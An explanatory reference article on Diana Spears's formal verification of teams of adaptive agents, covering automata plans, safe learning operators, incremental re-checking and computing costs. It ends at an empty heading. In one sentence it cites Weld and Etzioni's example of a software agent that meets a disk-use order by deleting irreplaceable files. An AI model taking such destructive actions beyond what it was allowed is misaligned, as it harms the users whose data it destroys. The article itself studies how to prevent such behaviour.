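# Diana Spears on verifying teams of adaptive agents

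## How a team's plans become one model that can be checked

Diana Spears is a computer scientist who studied how a team of robots or software agents can keep to fixed rules while its members revise their own plans. Her method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves or refutes statements about everything a system could do. Each agent's plan is a small graph of states and actions. A program combines the graphs into one and searches it for any course of action that would break a rule. After an agent changes its plan, the program repeats the search, though a proof makes this unnecessary for some changes and a partial search is enough for others.

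According to her 2009 curriculum vitae, Spears worked at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington from 1986 to 2001 and then joined the University of Wyoming. She published her early papers as Diana Gordon. Her first on this subject, *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning and introduced the idea of a learning step that provably preserves a property. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), a journal article, gave the full technical account and won one of the laboratory's publication awards.

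She returned to the subject in 2006 with a chapter, "Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents", in *Agent Technology from a Formal Perspective*, a NASA series volume she edited with Christopher Rouff, Michael Hinchey and two others. According to the book's preface, the chapter deals with agents that adapt their plans by evolutionary learning. It presents learning steps that need no new check and algorithms for a partial re-check, with running-time results showing that the partial re-check is substantially faster than a full one.

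### From Asimov's law to properties a program can test

Spears wanted agents to be adaptive, predictable and timely, demands that seem at first to conflict. Learning has side effects that make an agent harder to predict. Verification restores predictability but takes time, which an agent in the middle of a task may not have. She gives a cautionary example from a power shortage in New York in 1991. By her account, AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the local grid, but the grid overloaded and AT&T lost its own power. Its regional network broke down, and the failure spread to the national network and to air traffic control. People made the adjustment in this case, but she expected that software agents would one day make such adjustments themselves.

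The word "Asimovian" refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) called on the field to find credible and tractable ways of making agents obey this law before anyone released them into the world. In one of their examples, a software agent ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint is a condition that no action may make false, even if the user's orders require it. A "restore" constraint is a condition that the agent should put right by the time it finishes, if the orders allow it. The planner tests each new action against the dont-disturb constraints before adding it to the plan, and afterwards adds clean-up goals for the restore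 constraints.

That scheme makes the usual assumptions of classical planning, including that the agent is the only cause of change in the world, which is false once there is a second agent. Spears took up the call in the case of agents that learn, alone or in teams, and she tested the whole plan instead of each action. She considered the First Law too general to implement directly. In her scheme, the user supplies specific properties, such as never deleting a user's file, and an agent counts as Asimovian if it can verify in reasonable time whether those properties still hold after each adaptation. Her method has no concept of harm, so it gives no protection against harms that nobody specified as properties.

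### Two rovers and a lander

The running example in the 2000 paper is a planetary mission loosely modelled on Mars Pathfinder. A far rover, F, explores and gathers samples and data. An intermediary rover, I, carries them to a lander, L, which transmits the data to Earth. Each has a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton (FSA), which consists of a finite set of states, at least one of them initial, and rules for which actions lead from one state to the next.

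F has the states COLLECTING and DELIVERING and the actions F-collect and F-deliver. I has the states RECEIVING and DELIVERING and the actions I-receive and I-deliver. L has the states TRANSMITTING, PAUSING and RECEIVING and the actions L-transmit, L-pause and L-receive. The states and actions have similar names, but a state is a phase of the agent's task, and in some states the agent has a choice of actions. In TRANSMITTING, for example, L may transmit or pause. L's next state depends on its own action and on what rover I does in the same step.

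| L's present state | Actions open to L | Next state if I receives | Next state if I delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSMITTING | L-transmit, L-pause | RECEIVING after L-transmit, PAUSING after L-pause | TRANSMITTING |
| PAUSING | L-pause | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
| RECEIVING | L-receive | TRANSMITTING | RECEIVING |

Time runs in discrete steps. In each step, every agent picks an action that its state allows, observes the actions of the agents that its rules mention, and moves to its next state. The rules are deterministic, so a given combination of actions leads to only one next state, and complete, so the plan specifies a next state for anything the other agents might do. The plan doesn't specify how an agent chooses among its allowed actions, which might depend on a sensor reading, for example. Spears omits this on purpose because her properties concern which sequences of actions can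 occur, and checking every allowed choice also covers the one the agent makes.

The following four steps obey all three plans. They begin with F in COLLECTING, I in RECEIVING and L in TRANSMITTING.

| Step | Actions taken together | F's next state | I's next state | L's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F-collect, I-receive, L-transmit | DELIVERING | RECEIVING | RECEIVING |
| 2 | F-deliver, I-receive, L-receive | DELIVERING | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
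| 3 | F-deliver, I-receive, L-transmit | DELIVERING | DELIVERING | RECEIVING |
| 4 | F-deliver, I-deliver, L-receive | COLLECTING | RECEIVING | RECEIVING |

Each row treats three actions as one, and the product plan does the same for the whole example. Its states are joint states, each made up of one state from each agent, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of them. A joint action likewise combines one action from each agent, and there are also 12 of these because each agent in this example has as many actions as states.

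Formally, a plan consists of a set of states $V$, a set of initial states, and a table $M$ that gives for every ordered pair of states the transition condition, that is, the set of joint actions that lead from the first to the second. The product plan takes every combination of the agents' states and combines the conditions with a logical "and":

$$M\big((v_F,v_I,v_L),(w_F,w_I,w_L)\big) = M_F(v_F,w_F)\wedge M_I(v_I,w_I)\wedge M_L(v_L,w_L)$$

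The team can move from one joint state to another on a joint action exactly when that action satisfies each agent's rule for its own part of the move. If no joint action satisfies all three rules, the product plan has no edge between those two joint states. A joint state is initial if all its parts are initial. There are three initial joint states here, because F starts in COLLECTING, I starts in RECEIVING and L may start in any of its three states.

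One reason Spears gives for using automata is that designers can write any number of them separately and easily combine them afterwards. Another is that an automaton can run indefinitely, as a rover or a network controller has to, whereas classical plans, the standard form in AI planning at the time, end after a finite list of actions. She concedes that researchers knew much more about generating classical plans automatically, and that a set of rules may express the same behaviour more briefly. But rules interact in ways that make them very hard to verify.

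### Two properties and two searches

A global property is a requirement on the behaviour of the whole team, and Spears works with two classes of them. An Invariance property requires that a certain action or joint action never occur. Her example, P1, is that I never delivers while L is transmitting, which would have the lander taking in new data while it sends older data to Earth. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, this reads

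$$P1 = \Box\,\neg(\text{I-deliver}\wedge\text{L-transmit})$$

where the box means "at every step". A Response property requires that every occurrence of a trigger eventually lead to a given response. P2 says that if F delivers, then L will eventually receive:

$$P2 = \Box\,(\text{F-deliver}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\text{L-receive})$$

The diamond means "eventually", that is, at some finite time. The two classes correspond loosely to the two halves of Asimov's law, which forbid a robot from doing harm and from letting it happen.

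P2 is weaker than it sounds. It sets no deadline, so L could receive a thousand steps later and still comply. It also checks only the names of actions, not what happens to the samples. In step 2 of the run above, L performs L-receive while I is still receiving. This satisfies P2 for F's delivery in that step, although nothing has yet travelled from I to L. Spears calls the plans simplified, and a designer of a real mission would want a tighter property. The example shows how much verification depends on writing the right properties.

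Spears remarks that most readers could probably not tell from the graphs, small as they are, whether the three plans together satisfy P1 and P2. Model checking answers this by automatically searching the states that a plan can reach from its initial states. It either establishes that a property holds or returns a counterexample. Her model checker found that the product plan satisfies both properties.

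For Invariance properties, the search starts from each initial state, follows every edge, marks the states it has visited, and reports an error wherever a state allows a forbidden joint action. P1 forbids two of the 12 joint actions, the ones that combine I-deliver and L-transmit with either of F's actions. Step 3 of the run illustrates how the plans avoid them. The joint action that sends I to DELIVERING also sends L to RECEIVING, where L can only receive.

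For the single agent, Spears objects to blocking a forbidden action at run time, when the agent tries to take it, because this doesn't ensure that the plan without the action is a good one.

Response properties take more work to check because no single step violates them. They are violated by an endless run in which the trigger occurs and the response never does. Since the plan has finitely many states, any endless run must eventually enter a cycle, so the search looks for a cycle in which the response stays missing. It uses a second small automaton that represents the negation of the property. For P2, this automaton enters a "bad" state at the first F-deliver that still awaits its L-receive, and remains there as long as the response is missing. The program forms the product of this automaton with the team's plan, as if the negated property were a fourth agent. A depth-first search then visits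 every state the team can reach. Whenever it reaches a bad state, a second search, nested inside the first, looks for a path back to that state. If there is one, the team could repeat that cycle forever without the response occurring, and the property fails.

The rover example contains such a cycle. It starts from the joint state in which F and I are both in DELIVERING and L is in TRANSMITTING. F and I can only deliver, and L may transmit. F then returns to COLLECTING while the other two stay where they are. From there the agents can repeat F-collect, I-deliver and L-transmit indefinitely without changing state. F has delivered but L never receives, which violates P2, and every step also violates P1. The product plan still passes because no path leads from the three initial states to this cycle. If one did, the search for P1 would have found I-deliver together with L-transmit. The result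 therefore depends on which states are reachable, and a change to a single agent's plan can create a new path.

Both searches are exhaustive, so they are sound and complete, meaning they never pass a plan that violates the property and never reject one that satisfies it. For Response properties, however, the negated-property automaton tests only whether the first trigger gets its response, a version Spears calls First-Response. Her tables require deterministic automata, and no finite deterministic Büchi automaton (the kind she uses, which accepts or rejects infinite runs) can express the negation of the full Response property. Spears reports that the two versions are equivalent in some circumstances, including all her experiments.

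### Who learns, who combines and who checks

The first plans may come from a human designer or from an evolutionary algorithm, which perturbs a population of candidate plans and keeps the fitter ones. Spears assumes that these plans are verified and, if necessary, repaired before the agents are deployed. After deployment, each learning agent keeps one plan and makes one small change to it at a time, which suits an environment that changes gradually. The plan is checked after each change unless that kind of change has already been proved safe. If a check fails, its counterexample guides the choice of a different change or a repair, although Spears leaves repair methods to future work.

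Spears distinguishes two arrangements for a team. In the first, all agents share the product plan. The agent with the most computing power, which is the lander in the example, maintains it. The lander applies the learning to the plan, checks the result, repairs it if necessary and sends a copy to both rovers.

In the second arrangement, each agent keeps its own plan and does its own learning. The agents send their plans to L, which forms the product and checks the global properties. If the check fails, one or more agents repair their own plans. The product plan exists only for checking, and L must update it after any change that needs a check. Each of L's states is part of four of the 12 joint states, so changing what L does in TRANSMITTING may change the team's behaviour in four places, and in many more in a larger team.

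The guarantee applies to the real team only if the team behaves as the model assumes. Every agent must act in every time step, and all of them must change state at the same time. Each agent must also know what the others have done wherever its own rules refer to their actions. F's rules refer to I's actions, for instance, so F has to observe those actions or learn of them by message. If the message were lost, F might move to a different state from the one the product plan prescribes, and the check would not cover what happened next.

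Agents with separate plans also take turns learning. If they learned at the same time, agents F and I might each make a change that is harmless alongside the other's old plan but harmful alongside its new one. Finally, one agent must have enough computing power to do the checking for the whole team. The number of joint states multiplies with each added agent, and the checking agent's speed determines whether the answer arrives in time to be useful.

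## Which changes by one agent keep the team's guarantees

To save time, Spears sorts the changes an agent can make to its plan, which she calls learning operators, by whether they need a new check. An operator is safe for a class of properties if every plan that satisfies a property in that class still satisfies it after the change. She proves this once for each operator, and the proof holds for plans of any size, so an agent in the field only has to look up the result.

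### Deleting, adding and moving transitions

Spears builds all her operators from four primitives that change a plan's transition conditions, the entries of $M$. In the table, $z$ stands for a set of one or more joint actions, and 0 stands for the empty set, which means there is no transition.

| Primitive operator | Condition before | Condition after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition | $M(v_1,v_2)$, not 0 | 0 |
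| Specialise its condition | $M(v_1,v_2)$ | $M(v_1,v_2)\wedge\neg z$, still not 0 |
| Add a transition | 0 | $z$ |
| Generalise its condition | $M(v_1,v_3)$, not 0 | $M(v_1,v_3)\vee z$ |

An agent that gives up an action often needs several of these steps at once. For example, if F stops collecting in its COLLECTING state, it deletes the transition from COLLECTING back to itself, which required F-collect, and specialises the transition to DELIVERING, which now requires F-deliver. Spears treats these steps as a single operator, deleting an action, and defines adding an action in the same way.

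The two-step operators move $z$ from one transition to another that leaves the same state. The agent still has a rule for the same joint actions, but some of them now lead to a different state. The first step is a deletion or a specialisation and the second is an addition or a generalisation, which makes four combinations. Their practical advantage is that every joint action keeps exactly one next state, whereas a deletion alone can leave the agent with no rule for something the other agents do. Spears assumes that the learner avoids this.

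She singles out a two-step operator called "stay", which gives $z$ to the transition from a state back to itself. It suits an agent that should no longer leave its current state. For example, if rover I gets stuck at the lander, it can drop its transition from DELIVERING to RECEIVING and remain in DELIVERING whatever the others do.

Spears leaves out operators that add or delete states, because a state affects a property only through the transitions into and out of it. She had dealt with changes to the set of actions itself in her 1998 paper.

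### What the proofs establish for a single plan

A plan satisfies a property if every endless sequence of joint actions that it allows satisfies the property. Let $\mathcal{L}(S)$ be the set of these sequences for the old plan and $\mathcal{L}(S')$ the set for the new one. Deleting a transition or specialising its condition creates no new sequence, since every path through the new plan was already a path through the old one. Hence

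$$\mathcal{L}(S')\subseteq\mathcal{L}(S)$$

and whatever was true of all the old sequences is true of all the new ones. Spears proves this for whole transitions in her Theorem 1 and for conditions in Theorem 2. It follows that deletion, specialisation and deleting an action are safe for any property of this kind, including Invariance and Response.

Deleting a transition also preserves Response properties, even when the transition lies between a trigger and its response. Spears notes that one might expect the trigger to go unanswered in that case. The deletion removes every sequence that used the transition, and the remaining sequences keep the responses they already had.

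The proof doesn't cover requirements that something remain possible, such as that L can always get back to TRANSMITTING. Such a requirement doesn't apply to each sequence separately, and a deletion can easily violate it.

Adding and generalising introduce sequences that the earlier check did not cover. If an agent adds a reachable transition on a joint action that an Invariance property forbids, the property fails. Many additions are harmless, but the type of operator alone doesn't show which, so each one needs a check. An addition can also have wider effects than a generalisation, because it may make an unreachable part of the plan reachable, whereas a generalisation only allows new joint actions between two states that already had a transition.

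In a two-step operator the removal is harmless, so any danger comes from the second step. Invariance depends only on whether a forbidden joint action can occur, not on the order of events. By Theorem 3, an operator is safe for every Invariance property exactly when it cannot make anything newly reachable. Moving $z$ to an existing transition meets this condition, because $z$ could already occur in the state where the transition starts and the agent could already reach the state where it ends. "Stay" also meets it, because the agent remains in its current state. Moving $z$ to a new transition does not, because that transition may lead to a state the agent could not reach before.

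None of the two-step operators is safe for Response. Theorem 4 rules out a guarantee for any operator that can introduce a new sequence with an endlessly repeating part, because the repetition may begin after a trigger and never include the response. In Spears's counterexample, the property requires every action a to be followed eventually by d. Before the change, a takes the agent from STATE2 to STATE3, and d follows. The agent then applies "stay", which makes a lead from STATE2 back to STATE2. The agent can now take b and then repeat a forever, so d never occurs. The change still preserves every Invariance property, because a could already occur in STATE2.

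The rovers can run into the same problem if they share the product plan. Suppose F is in COLLECTING, I in RECEIVING and L in TRANSMITTING, and the team takes the joint action F-deliver, I-receive, L-transmit. If L applies "stay" to this action in the shared plan, all three agents remain where they are and can repeat the action forever. P1, which forbids I from delivering while L transmits, still holds because the change doesn't let the team do anything new. P2 fails because F delivers at every step and L never receives.

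### Why separate plans lose some guarantees

When each agent keeps its own plan, it applies the operator to that plan, but the property concerns the product plan. The lander's own plan doesn't satisfy P1 even before any learning. In TRANSMITTING, it includes a next state for the case in which I delivers while L transmits, and only the way I's plan fits together with L's prevents that case. A proof about L's plan alone therefore can't show whether an operator preserves the property for the team, so Spears works out how each operator changes the product plan.

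If one agent narrows its condition, the joint condition can only shrink or disappear, so deletion or specialisation in one agent's plan results in deletion, specialisation or both in the product.

Generalisation is less safe, because generalising one agent's transition condition can add a transition to the product. Suppose one agent moves from state 1 to state 2 on joint action d, and another stays in state 1′ on b but not on d. No joint action satisfies both conditions, so the product has no transition in which the first agent moves and the second stays. If the first agent generalises its condition to "d or b", both conditions allow b, and the product gains that transition. Considered alone, the first agent could already reach state 2, but perhaps never while the second was in state 1′.

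A "stay" by one agent can become a general move for the team, because the other agents can still change state. In Spears's example, she deletes the transition of the lander, L, from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING and lets L remain in TRANSMITTING under the same condition, that I receives and L transmits. Suppose the team is in (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING), with the states in the order F, I, L, and takes the joint action F-deliver, I-receive, L-transmit. Under the old plans, the team moves to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING). After the change, F and I move as before but L stays, so the team moves to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING).

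This joint state leads into the cycle that violates both P1 and P2. No run could reach that cycle under the old plans. Spears uses the example only to show that the state becomes reachable, but both violations follow from the agents' plans.

The stranded rover raises a further problem because, as Spears mentions, I's temporary plan would need DELIVERING as an initial state, and none of her operators covers a change of initial states. If L started in TRANSMITTING, I's only possible action would be to deliver, but L would be free to transmit, so P1 could fail in the first step.

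The table sets out the results for both arrangements. "Safe" means that the agent needs no new check of the property.

| Operator | Property | Shared plan | Separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, specialise, delete an action | Invariance and Response | Safe | Safe |
| Add a transition, generalise, add an action | Invariance and Response | Check | Check |
| Delete then generalise, specialise then generalise, "stay" | Invariance | Safe | Check |
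| Delete then generalise, specialise then generalise, "stay" | Response | Check | Check |
| Delete then add, specialise then add | Invariance and Response | Check | Check |

Spears considers the Invariance results for two-step operators significant because many important applications need only Invariance properties. But those results no longer apply when agents keep separate plans. An agent that keeps its own plan and limits itself to safe operators can only narrow what the team does. If it wants to give the team a new course of action, someone has to check the product plan, and Spears's partial re-checking algorithms are meant for these cases.

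Changes made with the operators that stay safe need no re-verification, so the lander doesn't even have to rebuild the product plan. The agents also don't have to take turns, as they do for other changes, because two deletions made at the same time still only remove sequences.

In Spears's example, the lander L needs such an operator because its transmitter is damaged. L deletes the action L-transmit from its TRANSMITTING state. This removes the transition to RECEIVING from L's plan, because that transition required L to transmit. It also specialises the transition from TRANSMITTING to itself, which now requires L to pause. P1 and P2 held before the change, so they still hold, and L can continue immediately.

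### Safe changes that leave a useless plan

One obvious objection to the result on deletion is that a plan stripped of all behaviour satisfies every property, because it allows no sequence that could violate one. A single deletion could bring the rovers to this point. L has only one action in RECEIVING, L-receive. If L deleted it, L could do nothing in RECEIVING, and every run of the team would bring L there within two steps. The product plan would then allow no endless sequence. P2, which requires L to receive after F delivers, would count as satisfied although L could never receive again.

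Spears accepts that the learner must guard against this by checking that the changed plan is not empty, that is, $\mathcal{L}(S')\neq\emptyset$. She does not describe how, saying only that she was developing efficient ways to make the check using knowledge of what the learner had changed. So even a safe operator requires some computation at run time, though the agent need not check the property again.

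A plan can also pass that test and still be useless, as the transmitter example shows. Rover I moves from RECEIVING to DELIVERING only when F delivers and L transmits in the same step. (If it could also do so while L paused or received, the original plans would have failed P1 or P2.) Once L has given up transmitting, rover I therefore never leaves RECEIVING. F keeps delivering, L performs L-receive in every third step, and P2 holds, but rover I never passes anything on to the lander. Since the team can continue like this forever, its plan is not empty. In Spears's scheme, the evolutionary algorithm's fitness function, which scores how well a plan serves the agent's goals, would have to detect that the mission has stalled.

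## Re-checking the team's plan after one agent changes

When no proof covers a change, the lander, L, has to check the team's plan again. It could do total re-verification, which means recombining all the agents' plans and searching the result from its initial states. Spears replaced both steps with shorter ones that deal only with what the change could have affected. These shorter steps assume that the team's plan satisfied the property before the change, so L must correct every earlier error first, because the shorter search might skip the part that contains it.

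Incremental re-verification already existed for software that people edit. Spears cites a model checker by Sokolsky and Smolka (1994) that was also designed to save time, but it worked on a single system and offered no way to trace how a change in one agent's plan affects a team's behaviour.

### Updating the joint table

Spears's programs store each plan as a table with a row for every state and a column for every joint action. Each entry gives the next state, or 0 if the current state doesn't allow that action. For the rovers, the product plan's table has 12 rows and 12 columns. Her procedure assumes that learning changes one entry in one agent's table, so in one of that agent's states, one joint action now leads to a different next state.

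L keeps the old joint table, finds the rows that contain the changed state, and recalculates only the column for the changed joint action in those rows. If any agent's plan doesn't allow the action, the entry is 0. Otherwise the entry combines the changed agent's new next state with the other agents' next states. A change to one entry of L's plan affects 4 of the 144 joint entries, because F and I have four combinations of states. A change to one entry of F's plan would affect six entries.

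Suppose that L is to remain in TRANSMITTING, instead of moving to RECEIVING, when the team takes the joint action F-deliver, I-receive, L-transmit. These are the four entries, with the states in the order F, I, L:

| Joint state | Next state before | Next state after | Reached by the earlier search |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING | DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING | DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING | Yes |
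| DELIVERING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING | DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING | DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING | Yes |
| COLLECTING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING | 0 | 0 | No |
| DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING | 0 | 0 | No |

The last two entries stay at 0 because I cannot receive while it is in DELIVERING.

Many useful changes involve more than one entry. L's rule for "I receives and L transmits" takes up two entries, one for each of F's actions, and adding an action to a state can take several. Spears left open whether it is better to check such changes one entry at a time, recheck the whole plan, or design new algorithms for sets of changes.

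### Restarting the search at the change

Running the full search on the updated table would save L only the work of rebuilding the table. Spears's second shortcut is to restart the search from the updated joint states instead of the team's initial states. L restarts only from those that the earlier search marked as visited, since the team could not reach the others before the change. From each restart state, L first follows only the changed joint action, then searches as usual, trying every action the plan allows.

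In the example, the search restarts from the first two joint states in the table. From both, the changed action leads to a state that the earlier search never reached, in which agents F and I are in DELIVERING and L is in TRANSMITTING. Agent I can deliver there while L transmits, so the search finds that the change violates P1. It has to visit only two joint states besides the ones it restarts from, and the forbidden combination is possible in both.

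For an Invariance property, L can keep the old marks on all states except the restart states. If the changed action leads to a state with a mark, the earlier search has already tested every action that can occur from there on, and it makes no difference that the team now arrives by another route. (If the team can reach a restart state again further on, the search follows the changed action from there too.)

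Response properties depend on the order of events, and the mark on a state doesn't record what happened before the team reached it. In the earlier "stay" example from the rovers' shared plan, the team could violate P2 by repeating one action in a joint state that the search had already examined. For Response properties, Spears therefore clears all the marks before the search restarts. The program also has to include the negated-property automaton in the joint table, as if it were another agent, and it runs the nested search for cycles from every bad state it reaches.

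Spears justifies the restart by pointing out that a changed entry can affect only the changed action, the state it leads to and whatever comes later. The partial search examines all of this as thoroughly as a full search would. The argument works for properties about what must happen later, such as Response, which she calls "downstream", and for properties such as Invariance that don't depend on order. It fails for "upstream" properties, which depend on what happened earlier. For example, if the rule were that L may transmit only after I has delivered at least once, a search that began in the middle of a run would have no record of whether I has delivered.

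### Two quick tests for generalisation

Generalisation cannot make any new state reachable in a single agent's plan or in a plan that the whole team shares. Spears therefore replaces the search with a few comparisons. As before, $y$ stands for the joint actions that the transition already allowed and $z$ for the new ones.

For an Invariance property, the program first checks whether the earlier search visited the state where the transition starts. If it didn't, the team can never use the new actions and the change passes. Otherwise, the program compares $z$ with the list of forbidden joint actions, and the change passes if none of them are in $z$. The old plan satisfied the property, so only the actions in $z$ could violate it.

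The test for Response properties rejects any change in which $z$ contains a trigger. If every action in $y$ is a response, the test also requires every action in $z$ to be one, because some run may have depended on this transition for its response. If $y$ contains an action that is not a response, the team could already take the transition without responding, and the property still held. No run can then have depended on the transition for its response, so $z$ only has to be free of triggers.

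Suppose the rovers share a plan, F is in DELIVERING, and I and L are both in RECEIVING. The only joint action available is F-deliver, I-receive, L-receive. Now suppose a change would also let L pause in this joint state, with the same next state as before. The change passes the Invariance test because P1 doesn't forbid the new joint action. It fails the Response test because the new action contains the trigger, F-deliver, without the required response from L. The test is right to reject the change, since F could then keep delivering forever while L only paused.

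The same test can reject a harmless change. Suppose F is in COLLECTING, with I and L again in RECEIVING, and the new joint action is F-collect, I-receive, L-pause. The test rejects this action because both actions that the transition allowed before include L-receive and this one doesn't. But P2 would still hold. The team is in this joint state only at the start or just after L has received, so no delivery still needs a response, and after the pause L must receive again within three steps.

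For P2, the ban on new triggers also means that no generalisation that lets F deliver in a new situation can pass the quick test. Spears suggests running the partial search when a change fails this test, instead of rejecting the change. That would remove the ban and the false alarms, and changes that pass would still need only the quick test.

Neither test is valid when agents have separate plans, because a generalisation by one agent can then add a transition to the product plan. The tests check only the actions on one transition, so they would miss a forbidden action that becomes possible later in the plan. These agents need the partial search even for a generalisation.

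### Where the partial search raises a false alarm

The table gives Spears's claims for each procedure, with the names she uses in the 2000 paper. An unsound procedure could miss a violation, and an incomplete one can raise a false alarm.

| Procedure | Name | Applies to | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the joint table, then search it fully | $Inc_{prod}$ with $Total_{I}$ or $Total_{AT}$ | All arrangements | Yes | Yes |
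| Partial search for Invariance | $Inc_{I-NI}$ | All arrangements | Yes | Yes |
| Partial search for Response | $Inc_{AT-NI}$ | All arrangements | Yes | Not for First-Response |
| Generalisation test for Invariance | $Inc_{gen-I}$ | Single or shared plan | Yes | Yes |
| Generalisation test for Response | $Inc_{gen-R}$ | Single or shared plan | Yes | No |

Spears explains that First-Response concerns only the first trigger, but a restarted search cannot determine whether it begins before or after that trigger, so it may report a later trigger that goes unanswered. She regards this as an advantage. In her experimental set-up, any failure reported this way would violate the full Response property.

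Spears's claim that the partial search for Invariance is complete is too strong when agents keep separate plans. She argues that this search identifies errors in the same way as the full search and that the order of actions doesn't matter for Invariance, but she overlooks that a change can make a restart state unreachable. The following counterexample is this reference's own analysis.

Agent A has two states, 1 and 2. It can do only p in state 1 and only r in state 2, and it never changes state. Agent B has three states, x, y and z. It can do only s in x and y, but it can do s or t in z. The joint action ps, in which A does p and B does s, takes B from x to y and from y to z. The joint action rs also takes B from x to y, but then keeps it in y. B never leaves z. The team starts in (1,x), and the property forbids the joint action rt.

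Before any learning, the team moves from (1,x) to (1,y) and then to (1,z), where it stays. A never does r, so the property holds, and the search marks all three joint states. A then changes one entry in its table, so that ps takes it from state 1 to state 2.

| Restart state | Next state on ps before | Next state on ps after | Still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,x) | (1,y) | (2,y) | Yes |
| (1,y) | (1,z) | (2,z) | No |
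| (1,z) | (1,z) | (2,z) | No |

Under the new plans, the team goes from (1,x) to (2,y) and repeats rs there forever. B can't do t in y, so rt never occurs and the property still holds. But the partial search restarts from all three joint states because the earlier search marked them all. From (1,y) it follows ps to (2,z), where A does r and B may do t, so it reports a violation that the team can never commit.

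The false alarm arises because one change to A's plan altered three entries in the joint table, and the first alteration cut off the only route to the other two restart states. This can't happen with a single or shared plan, where one changed entry belongs to only one state. If the team could reach that state before the change, it still can, because the route there doesn't depend on what the team does after arriving. It also can't happen if the agent only adds or generalises, since neither removes a route. Spears's claim holds in these cases, provided the marks are up to date. They may be outdated if the agent has recently deleted a transition, because deletion needs no new check and so no search runs to remove the marks from states the team can no longer reach. Outdated marks could cause the same kind of error in the generalisation test for Invariance.

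All these errors are false alarms. The partial search still finds every new violation, so it never leads the team to adopt a harmful change, though it may lead the team to give up a harmless one. L could confirm each alarm with a full search of the updated table, which would take extra time only when a check fails.

### After a failed check

Spears describes two responses to a failed check. The agent can go back to its old plan, try another learning operator and check the result, or it can keep what it has learned and repair the plan elsewhere. She allows repair only after procedures that find all the errors and raise no false alarms, since an agent might otherwise repair a plan that has no fault. By that rule, L should not start a repair based on a partial search of separate plans unless a full search has confirmed the error. The generalisation test for Response also gives too little information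 for a repair, because it only flags the change as inadvisable and doesn't produce a run that shows what would go wrong.

The 2000 paper contains no repair algorithm, but Spears points to possible sources of ideas, such as methods that use counterexamples to revise a logical theory and repair methods from classical planning. She leaves open whether repairing a plan would be quicker than trying another operator and checking again. Without a repair method, an agent has no systematic way to keep a valuable change that causes one violation elsewhere in the team.

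Spears worked on a related problem with Kiriakos Kiriakidis using supervisory control, a branch of control theory that also models systems as automata. One automaton represents the system being controlled, called the plant, and another, the supervisor, restricts what the plant may do. In the 2000 paper, Spears wrote that they were applying principles of efficient re-verification to supervisory control, so that the supervisor could change along with the plant and the properties would still hold. Spears's CV lists six joint papers from 2000 to 2004.

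The last of these papers, *Reconfigurable robot teams* (Gordon-Spears and Kiriakidis, 2004), covers teams of robots on land, in the air or under water whose members may go offline. Control theorists distinguish controllable events, which a supervisor can prevent, from uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. The supervisor in this design acts only through controllable events, but its structure adapts when uncontrollable ones occur. After the team loses a robot, learning and verification are used to restore supervision and assure the behaviour of the remaining robots.

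This extends the earlier work to changes that no agent chose. A lander that fails a check after learning can return to its previous plan, but a team that has lost a robot cannot undo the loss. Trying another operator is no longer enough, so the supervisor has to change. This is a form of repair, applied to the supervisor rather than to the agents' plans.

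## What the checks cost in computing time

The time it takes to check a global property grows exponentially with the number of agents, because a full check may have to visit every joint state. Spears notes this at the start of her 2000 paper. The rovers and the lander have only 12 joint states. The largest team with timings in the paper has three agents with 45 states each, which gives 45³, or 91,125, joint states. With 12 joint actions, the team's joint table has 1,093,500 entries.

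A fourth agent with 45 states would multiply the joint states by 45, to about 4.1 million. If it had two actions of its own, it would also double the number of joint actions, and the table would grow 90-fold to about 98 million entries. The agent that checks the team has to store this table as well as search it, because all the shortcuts for re-checking start from the old table.

Researchers in the 1990s could check some very large systems. Spears cites one with 10¹²⁰ states, more than 72 agents with 45 states each could produce together. But she points out that many of the techniques behind such results worked only for certain kinds of system, few were fully automatic, and nobody had designed them to re-check a plan after learning.

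### The worst case

In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of agents, $N$ is the number of joint states, $A$ is the number of joint actions, and $m$ is the number of states in the agent that learned. For Response properties, $Q$ is the number of states in the negated-property automaton and $B$ is the number of bad states in the combined table. $O$ notation describes how the time grows and ignores constant factors.

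| Task | Invariance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Build the joint table | $O(NAn)$ | $O(NQAn)$ |
| Update it after one changed entry | $O(Nn/m)$ | $O(NQn/m)$ |
| Search it fully | $O(NA)$ | $O((B+1)NQA)$ |
| Search it from the changed states | $O(NA)$ | $O((B+1)NQA)$ |

To build the table, the program fills in every entry and consults up to $n$ agents' plans for each. An update takes less time because it involves only one state of one agent and one joint action, which removes a factor of $m$ and a factor of $A$. With three 45-state agents, a single change affects 45² = 2,025 entries, or one in 540. Update time still grows exponentially with the number of other agents, and a fourth 45-state agent would raise the number of affected entries to 91,125.

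A full search for an Invariance property looks at each entry at most once. For a Response property, the first search may look at every entry, and the nested search may do so again for each bad state, which gives the factor $B+1$.

Restarting from the changed states does not improve the worst case, because the changed action may lead to a state from which the team can reach every other joint state. Spears says that Sokolsky and Smolka's incremental checker had the same weakness but also did well in practice.

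Only the two quick tests for generalisation avoid the factor $N$. The Invariance test takes time $O(|z||f|)$, where $z$ is again the set of newly allowed actions and $f$ is the set of forbidden joint actions. The Response test takes $O(|y||r|+|z|(|t|+|r|))$, where $y$ is the set of actions the transition already allowed, $t$ the set of triggers and $r$ the set of responses. Both tests may slow down in a larger team, because the number of joint actions also multiplies as agents join, but they don't slow down as the agents' plans gain states.

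### Timings for agents with separate plans

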